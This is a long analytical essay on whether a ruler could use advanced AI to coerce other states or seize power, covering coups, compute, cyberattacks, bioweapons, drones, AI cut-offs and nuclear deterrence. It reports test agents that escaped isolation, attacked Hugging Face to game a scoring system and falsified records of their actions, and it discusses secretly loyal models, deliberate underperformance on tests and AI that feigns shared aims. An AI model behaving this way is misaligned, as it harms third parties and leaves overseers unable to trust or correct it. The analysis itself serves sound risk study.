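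A ruler's easiest route is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. No company can then withdraw it or monitor what he does with it, and his engineers can retrain it to stop refusing orders. But open models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

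An open model cannot give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because every other government can download the same file. A ruler might still be able to use one for the least ambitious kind of extortion, against a weaker state with old software and few specialists to defend it.

### Taking over the state with AI

The eventual ruler need not hold office at the start. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Its main concern is the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. The paper considers AI that would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which was far beyond anything that existed when it was written.

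Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI replaced soldiers, officials and workers, a leader could give it orders that they would have rejected.

A ruler could gain command of the leading AI without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a powerful rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but in the rush they don't specify which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Robots could be enough for a coup even if they made up only part of the army,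 since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its institution while secretly serving one person. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to build the next generation of models with a secret loyalty to him, and those models pass it on to their successors. Years later, the army buys systems descended from those models, tests them and finds nothing wrong.

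Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims. Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover, and says that building it into a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. If AI did the work, the deception would be harder to discover and colleagues would be less likely to notice the work. Detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting and too little access to its models and training data.

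The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have AI abilities that nobody else has. A company's employees can now use its newest models with few restrictions, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer people use them. A chief executive could still demand full access for himself, and a head of state could demand it on grounds of national security. Once AI can also do the research, neither would need human researchers, who would otherwise know what the AI can do. Either leader could have it find weak points in the constitution, break into the army's autonomous weapons or design new ones in secret. He could also tell it to do badly in tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

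These dangers reinforce one another, as a fictional scenario in Forethought's report shows. In 2030, the US government merges its AI development into one project under a Dr Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and uses it to make every later system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces buy their drones and tanks from his project. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. A ruler who set up a state programme would face the same risk from the person running it.

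Someone who took power this way would be a personalist ruler, a leader whom no party, army or court can restrain or remove by regular means. He could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him. Forethought argues that if the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, he might go on to control the rest of the world.

This is a forecast, and it assumes very advanced AI that is widely used in government and the armed forces. The danger is much smaller if several projects have similar abilities, because each could check the others. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also defended competition as a counterweight to concentrated power in November 2026, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. They have a stake in this argument because they run one of the competitors, but Forethought,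 which has no such stake, makes much the same point.

### How far ahead the leader is

The political scientist Colin Kahl, in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), estimates that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. Other estimates use different measures but reach similar results. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, for example, counts chips by where they are instead of who owns them.

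| What the figure measures | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute that each country's firms control, January 2026 | About 70% | About 10% | Foreign Affairs |
| Leading AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% for the five largest cloud and internet companies alone | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by location, 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of large clusters of AI chips, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Segal |

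The lowest Chinese figure leaves out both the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI reports that their combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, and Google alone holds about a quarter. A ruler of the United States could therefore reach most of the world's AI compute through five companies. Almost every country other than the United States and China has little compute within its borders for a ruler to seize.

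China will probably not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest source of AI computing power, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. A shortage of high-speed memory limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

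The gaps in ability between the best models are much smaller than the gaps in compute. Kahl writes that for many everyday uses, such as drafting text or writing routine code, the best Chinese models are almost as good as the best American ones. The leading American companies' models are also close to each other. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that in November 2026 OpenAI's newest large model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of AI abilities and trailed it by three points on another.

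So an advantage of about seven to one in compute has come with only a modest lead in models. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a ruler can run, so two rulers with equally good models could have AI workforces of very different sizes. Comparisons of released models may also understate the lead, because companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them.

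### Whether months could become dominance

In the dominance doctrine, a compounding lead depends on an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and that research speeds up tenfold once AI can do all of it. The leader reaches that point three months before the rival, and in that time makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it is still three months behind, but the gap between their models is ten times as large.

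Forethought adds that a leader could use a temporary advantage to buy more chips, sabotage competitors or lobby for restrictions on them. Many AI researchers also expect a great acceleration. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

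In the same example, the lead might not bring dominance. Three months after the leader's AI designed a weapon, the rival's AI could design it too, so the ruler would have to build, test and use it within that time. The gap would shrink again if the acceleration soon ran into diminishing returns, and it would disappear if the rival stole the leader's model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI would be a mistake even if it brought a decisive strategic advantage. They also argue that the first country to build it may be less likely to gain such an advantage than advocates of a race suppose, and they doubt that winning would let it dominate the losers completely. If it could not, the losers could at least resist jointly and might catch up in time. CNAS notes that to gain power from AGI, a state would have to apply it to particular tasks more cheaply than it could do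 them by other means, which may sometimes prove unworkable. Some sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite also note that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

By late 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the work of building AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the crucial role of AI coding agents in the industry's engineering may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Amodei distinguished this from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor does the same. According to Portfolio, he said on 30 November 2026 that full recursive self-improvement did not yet exist but could come soon.

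If one company's AI had begun to speed up its own development, that company should have started to pull ahead of the others. The similar scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models give no sign of this. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that all the leading companies are accelerating together, or that one of them is keeping a lead secret. A shared acceleration would be of little use to the ruler, since his rivals' AI would improve as fast as his own.

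### An AI that refuses nothing and an AI that stops at nothing

"Ruthless AI" can mean a tool that carries out any order, or an agent that pursues its own goal by whatever means work. The ruler wants the tool, because it has no aims of its own and so stops when he tells it to. The "helpful-only" models that AI companies' employees use are already fairly close to this, since they have few safety restrictions.

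A ruthless AI agent might accept the ruler's orders and still do things he never wanted. If he told it to prepare a blackout in one country, it might break into another country's systems to make the task easier, then hide what it had done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the extreme case, in which AGI with goals at odds with ours seeks power and resources because these help with almost any goal. Forethought warns that people might stage a coup with AI that only pretended to share their aims, and later lose power to it.

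In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents in a milder way while testing how well several models could break into software. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it meant to keep the agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI, after two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI.

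Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that, through an oversight, were impossible to complete, and they were looking for a way to make the automated scoring system pass them anyway. They attacked mainly to find clues about how that system worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but still joined in. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents went to all this effort because they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

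OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but that the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to be capable of the same soon.

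The evidence is limited because OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, and because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation were also pursuing a test score, which is very different from seeking power over people. OpenAI stopped the tests and restricted access to the weights of the model mainly responsible.

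The incident would still worry a careful ruler. OpenAI traces it to four habits in its models: cheating to gain a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission and taking on goals from other agents. Someone who wants an AI that never gives up and lets no rule stop it is requesting the first two habits. Taking on other agents' goals might let an enemy's AI redirect the ruler's. A company that was studying its own models needed more than a week to notice an attack, and a ruler whose subordinates were afraid to bring him bad news might need longer.

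Extortion makes the problem worse, because the ruler can't credibly promise to spare governments that comply unless he can call the AI off. If the AI kept attacking after a government had complied, his next promise would be worthless. If it attacked a nuclear power without his orders, it could start a war he had tried to avoid.

### The people he would still need

For now, the ruler depends on other people whichever route he takes. He needs engineers most while they are building the AI that could replace them, and they can then resign, warn the public or do the work badly. They could also give the AI a hidden loyalty to somebody else. An established autocrat can frighten or reward them, as he does his generals, but he cannot easily check their work without other engineers or an AI he already trusts.

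He would also need new chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. If these companies stopped supplying him, his existing chips would keep working, but he would fall behind quickly. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a ruler who started with 30 per cent of it and got no new chips would have 9 per cent after one year and less than 3 per cent after two. A ruler who relied on foreign cloud companies could lose his compute much sooner. Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute.

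Electricity is a more immediate weakness. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. The staff of a power station or data centre could stop such a machine within minutes. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but replacing these workers would take far better robots than exist today.

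The ruler therefore depends on many people, but most of them would not know what they were helping him do. An officer ordered to bomb a city knows what the order means and can refuse, but a technician at a power station sees only that a data centre is drawing its usual load, whether the AI inside is translating documents or preparing to shut down a neighbouring country's grid. Only the few people who could read the ruler's instructions to the AI could object in time, and exclusive access would let him choose those people.

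## What harm an AI could put in a ruler's hands

A ruler with a highly capable AI could threaten a neighbour with four kinds of harm: shutting down its electricity grid, starting an epidemic, attacking it with large numbers of autonomous weapons, and cutting off AI services on which its economy relies. Governments could do much of this before they had AI. AI matters to such a ruler if it makes the harm larger, faster to prepare or easier to repeat, or if it replaces people who might refuse to take part.

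### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

To black out a city, hackers have to get into a power company's network, find the computers that control its equipment, learn how they work and interfere with them. This can take experts months, and most governments employ few people who can do it. An AI with the same skills would let a ruler prepare attacks on dozens of companies at once.

Some of the best public measurements of how much of this work AI can do alone come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", for practising attacks. One range imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range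 in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show how much Anthropic's model had improved, but the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

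AISI also tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than this trend. AISI did not know whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

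The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The AI starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, some common security tools are missing, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

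Even a modest chance of detection at each step would make a long attack much harder. Suppose an AI could always complete all 32 steps if nobody interfered, but each step carried a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shut it out. It would finish only about 19 per cent of its attempts (0.95 to the power of 32). But if it attacked ten such companies independently, it would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one. A ruler who only wants to do damage somewhere in a country is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who has promised to black out a particular city on a particular day.

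In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get this rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

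An attacker would need flaws like these to break into a network, a step AISI's ranges didn't test. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the tests it describes were on widely used software, not on a power company whose staff were trying to stop the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did compromise a real company's systems, but that is far short of controlling a power grid.

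Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated what its models could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they observed GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, the ruler's victims may be able to buy an equally good AI from another company and use it to find their own weak points before he does.

A ruler would still need some human help. Power stations contain equipment of many makes and ages, and attackers may have to study the same machines to learn how to damage them. Some control systems are not connected to the internet, so someone has to carry the malicious code inside. An AI cannot do this work from a data centre, so the ruler would rely on the state's intelligence officers.

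The harm could range from a few hours' inconvenience to many deaths, for instance if a blackout lasted through a cold winter. So far the effects have been closer to the lower end. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and its allies linked to Russia cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Workers restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. Manual controls, spare parts and offline backups would reduce the harm an AI-run attack could do, even if they didn't keep the attackers out.

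A cyberattack is also harder to repeat than a bombing raid. Once the victim's engineers learn how the attackers got in, they can close that route and warn other companies. An AI that kept finding new flaws could replace the lost routes. The ruler's success would then depend on whether his AI found flaws faster than the defenders' AI repaired them.

### What cyberattacks have won so far

Governments have attacked each other's computers for more than two decades but have won few concessions by doing so. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, studied cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. It found that they seldom changed a rival's behaviour, and that the ones that did usually accompanied other kinds of pressure.

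In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, and its banks, newspapers and ministries then faced weeks of cyberattacks. Estonia blamed Russia and kept the memorial in its new place. In 2022 a cyberattack disrupted government services in Albania, which was sheltering an Iranian opposition group. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in response.

Neither case is a full test of extortion, because nobody presented a clear demand with a deadline and a promise to stop. The harm was also small, and a government that had put up with weeks of unreachable websites might give in to avoid a month without electricity. The record is therefore better evidence of which cyberattacks states have been willing to make than of the worst that one could do.

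A more serious threat may already exist inside American infrastructure. In February 2024 the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies joined allied governments in warning about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. The group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies believed that China was "pre-positioning", or preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. China denied involvement.

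China is not known to have demanded anything in return for leaving the networks alone. The agencies' account suggests that China was preparing for a war, perhaps over Taiwan, and the access might also deter the United States from joining one. Human hackers hid for years, so a ruler could plausibly use AI to do the same in more places. But that advantage can be lost once the hackers are discovered. In this case, the agencies published the hackers' methods so that other companies could look for signs of them.

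### Biological weapons

A contagious disease could do far more harm than a blackout. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. They fear that engineered diseases could spread faster and resist treatment, and that without extensive preparation a single release could kill most people on Earth. Their forecast assumes that AI will compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, making such diseases cheaper to engineer and reducing the expertise required.

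*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI already makes biological work easier. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They all had an equipped laboratory and eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without some of their usual safety filters.

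Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could be due to chance. People in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. The AI models often gave wrong answers in the task that needed the most detailed genetic analysis, and the beginners could not always tell.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from 0.7 to 2.6 times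 was plausible.

AISI's own studies suggest a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. This result and that of Hong and colleagues can both be true, because beginners may find it much easier to learn what to do and still lack the practical skill to do it.

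We can learn little from this about a ruler with a state programme, because he doesn't need beginners. He can employ experienced biologists and give them years to work. He also has laboratories and can get materials, which the trial either supplied or left out. AI would matter to him if it let his experts do something they otherwise couldn't, or do it sooner. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

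Anthropic's findings in 2026 are more relevant to a state. In June it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safety filters. In the system card, a document about the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A ruler who controlled such a model could remove the safeguards and, on Anthropic's assessment, get substantial help with dangerous work, though not enough for the most serious category the company tracks. Outsiders can't easily check where Anthropic set that threshold.

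Most of the work would still be physical. AI can suggest experiments, but people have to carry them out, and living things take time to grow however fast the AI works. The programme would also need willing workers who never spoke about it. A determined state can find such people, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a large secret programme for two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. But because the programme was secret, the Soviet government could not openly threaten anyone with it.

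Contagious disease is also badly suited to extortion, because the ruler can't control it after releasing it. It might spread to his own people and allies, or to a country that had just given in to him. In the inequality from the first section, this raises *a*, the chance that a target suffers the harm despite complying. A government that expected the disease to cross its borders anyway would gain little by giving up a province. The ruler also couldn't demonstrate the threat on a small scale, as he could with a one-hour blackout, without risking a full outbreak.

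A ruler might immunise his own population before releasing a contagious disease, but a vaccination campaign for millions of people would be difficult to hide, and the disease could mutate until the vaccine stopped working. An agent that did not spread from person to person would be easier to confine but would do much less harm. Contagious disease is therefore mainly a threat of last resort, for a ruler who wants others to fear what he might do if he were about to lose power.

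Governments can prepare for an epidemic without knowing who might start it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment, building systems to detect and track new diseases, and installing a type of ultraviolet light that makes indoor air safer. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so a country could justify the cost even if no ruler ever threatened it. But they take years to put in place and would be of little use to a government that started after receiving an ultimatum.

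### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human operator. Remotely piloted drones need people to fly them and a radio link, which an enemy can jam. AI removes both limits and could coordinate thousands of drones in one attack. It could also help design the drones and run the factories that make them.

Such weapons would appeal to a ruler who wants to extort concessions mainly because, like a conventional army, they could seize what he demands without destroying it. He could also adjust the harm to the size of his demand by attacking anything from one radar station to an entire air force.

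Holding the territory afterwards would be harder. Flying drones can stop people from moving around a city, but they can't govern it or run its factories. The ruler would need soldiers and officials for that, or robots that could replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, although they expect rapid improvement.

They also calculate that if lethal drones became no bigger than a large beetle, a single hangar could store one for every human being. The calculation covers only storage, and leaves open how anyone would make billions of such machines, power them for a long journey or get them to their targets. A ruler who could do those things would have a weapon of mass destruction that didn't damage buildings, but nobody is close to having one.

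The main constraint on larger drones that exist now is industrial capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a high-technology factory takes one to three years to build. The fastest they mention, Tesla's Shanghai plant, took ten months. In one of their examples, each automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a ruler who began with a tenth of a rival's industrial capacity would need about eight years to catch up, even if the rival built nothing.

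MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could be much faster once robots do most of the work, with output perhaps doubling in months. But they say people would have to build the first advanced robots, so this growth would begin gradually. A ruler whose AI was only a few months ahead would probably lose his lead before his factories had made enough weapons to matter.

Cheap drones can already hit expensive targets. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a shot-down drone damaged another in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. A month later Iran threatened to destroy a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates, but did not do so.

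A ruler who threatened these attacks would also be exposed to them, because he would depend on large data centres that he couldn't move, and his victims could buy long-range drones too. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that building and operating a drone swarm is much cheaper than protecting against one. If that remains true, a small country may be unable to stop an attack but still able to retaliate. It could also disperse its forces, protect a few essential sites and improve its air defences, including with drones that shoot down other drones.

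The ruler could easily repeat the harm while his factories kept running. Each drone might be good for only one attack, but using it would not reveal a secret flaw in the victim's systems that the victim could then repair. The victim would still learn how the drones behave and adapt, as armies do in any long war, so the ruler would have to keep changing his designs.

### Cutting off access to AI

A ruler could also threaten to cut off technology that other countries already use. If their companies, hospitals and ministries rely on AI that runs in his country, or on its chips and cloud services, he can order his companies to stop supplying them. Truman made a similar decision in 1945 when he withheld supplies from the French army. A ruler needs no weapon to do this, and the AI could be an ordinary commercial model.

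In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could do this. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

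The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Two weeks later the government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and agencies got access, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

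None of the published accounts mentions a demand on a foreign government, so if there was coercion, its target was the company. The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. To get the models back, Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

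The episode therefore involved denying access without extortion, and a ruler would need more than that. It shows that a government can cut off every foreign user of a leading model within hours, with a single letter and no new law. But this order also cut off Americans. To put pressure on one country, a ruler would need a narrower order, such as one requiring companies to block only customers in that country.

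Such a cut-off has advantages as a way of coercing other states. The ruler would lose some revenue and goodwill, but a cut-off would be much less likely than an attack to start a war, so his threat would be easier to believe. He could also begin with one service and add others. Because he could restore them all as soon as the victim complied, his promise to do so would be more credible than a promise to recall a disease or repair a power station.

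Cutting off a country's access to AI may do too little harm to coerce its government. Suppose that AI from the ruler's country accounts for 4 per cent of a victim's economic output, and that the victim replaces it steadily over the six months after a cut-off. The total loss is 1 per cent of one year's output, and few governments would give up territory to avoid that. If replacing it took three years, the loss would be 6 per cent of a year's output, comparable to a severe recession. The ruler's leverage thus depends on how much his victims use his country's AI and how long they would need to replace it.

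Models are fairly easy to replace. Customers who lost Fable 5 could use another company's model, and if the ruler stopped every company in his country from serving them, they could download an open-weight model some months behind the best. Compute is a bigger problem, because most countries have too little to run those models on a large scale. Clancy and Naugle compare such a country to one whose air force relies on foreign aircraft and on airfields it could suddenly lose.

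Only a ruler of the United States could do this to most of the world, since American companies own most of the chips. Even he would have to consider what other countries could withhold from him. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Farrell, 2025) describes how American officials hoped to use their control over advanced chips to slow China's progress in AI. But China turned out to have similar control over rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the United States softened its threats to keep the supply coming.

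The threat also gets weaker with use. After one cut-off, every foreign customer has a reason to keep a second supplier, store an open model or buy its own chips. A ruler might do better never to carry out the threat and to let other countries become more dependent, but he would then have to wait years for the leverage he wanted.

### How these harms compare with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons can do enormous harm, and that harm is almost certain to follow once a leader orders it. None of the AI-related harms is both enormous and almost certain. The table gives rough judgements for a well-resourced state using AI like that of late 2026. Speed means how soon the victim suffers after the order, and visibility means how easily other countries can see the ruler's preparations.

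| Kind of harm | Scale | Speed | Certainty | Reusability | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One city to several countries | Minutes to hours | High, as few defences exist | Each warhead works once, but large arsenals have thousands | High for missiles and tests, low for submarines at sea |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Usually local and temporary, possibly national | Seconds to hours, after months of preparation | Low against a particular well-defended target | Poor, unless AI keeps finding new flaws | Very low |
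| Contagious disease | Possibly greater than a nuclear war | Weeks to months | Very low, as nobody can predict or direct the spread | Poor, and the ruler cannot stop it | Low |
| Mass-produced autonomous weapons | One building to an entire army | Hours to days, after years of building factories | Moderate, depending on the victim's defences | Good while the factories keep running | High for large factories, low for small stockpiles |
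| Loss of access to AI | Economic, and greater for dependent countries | Access ends within hours, but losses build up over months | High that access ends, uncertain how much it hurts | Moderate, as victims find other suppliers | High dependence is visible, but the order needs little preparation |

A ruler could make up for some of these weaknesses by combining the threats. He might start by cutting off AI services, then black out a city for a few hours, with a drone army at the border in case the victim still refused. Valeriano and his colleagues' findings suggest that cyberattacks work better with this kind of support. The combination would be most dangerous for a small country without nuclear weapons or reliable allies. A nuclear power could answer any of these attacks with a nuclear strike, whose effect would be far more certain, unless the ruler could also use his AI against its nuclear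 forces and the systems that command them.

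## Whether AI could remove the risk of nuclear retaliation

To safely give a nuclear power an ultimatum, the ruler would need to be able to destroy its nuclear weapons before launch, keep the launch order from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Otherwise, he could still press for small concessions, but not for anything the target would risk nuclear war to keep.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, distinguishes two kinds of advantage AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries by other means while their nuclear deterrents still work. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and leave every rival at one state's mercy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI might make a monopoly possible, for instance by exposing submarines or perfecting missile defence. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence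 in the Age of AGI* (2025) reports Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

Fearon argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If AI only made the ruler richer and better armed, he would be in much the same position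 as they are.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical paper on the race to AGI, includes a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the target, V the value of succeeding, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. Leaving out the cost of the attack itself, the strike pays only if

π × V > (1 − π) × D

If the ruler would lose ten times as much from retaliation as he could gain, he needs a chance of success above 91 per cent, and above 99 per cent if he would lose a hundred times as much.

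### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but the sea distorts sound and is often noisier than the submarine. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

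AI could pick out faint signs of submarines by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a dense network of satellites that scans the oceans. Radar would search for the slight wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface, and lasers would search the top 200 metres of water in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. He thinks AI could make projects like this affordable by the mid-2030s.

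Most specialist research is more sceptical. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI-assisted listening would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues were more worried in *Transparent Oceans?*, which looked ahead to the 2050s. They warn in its full title that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable".

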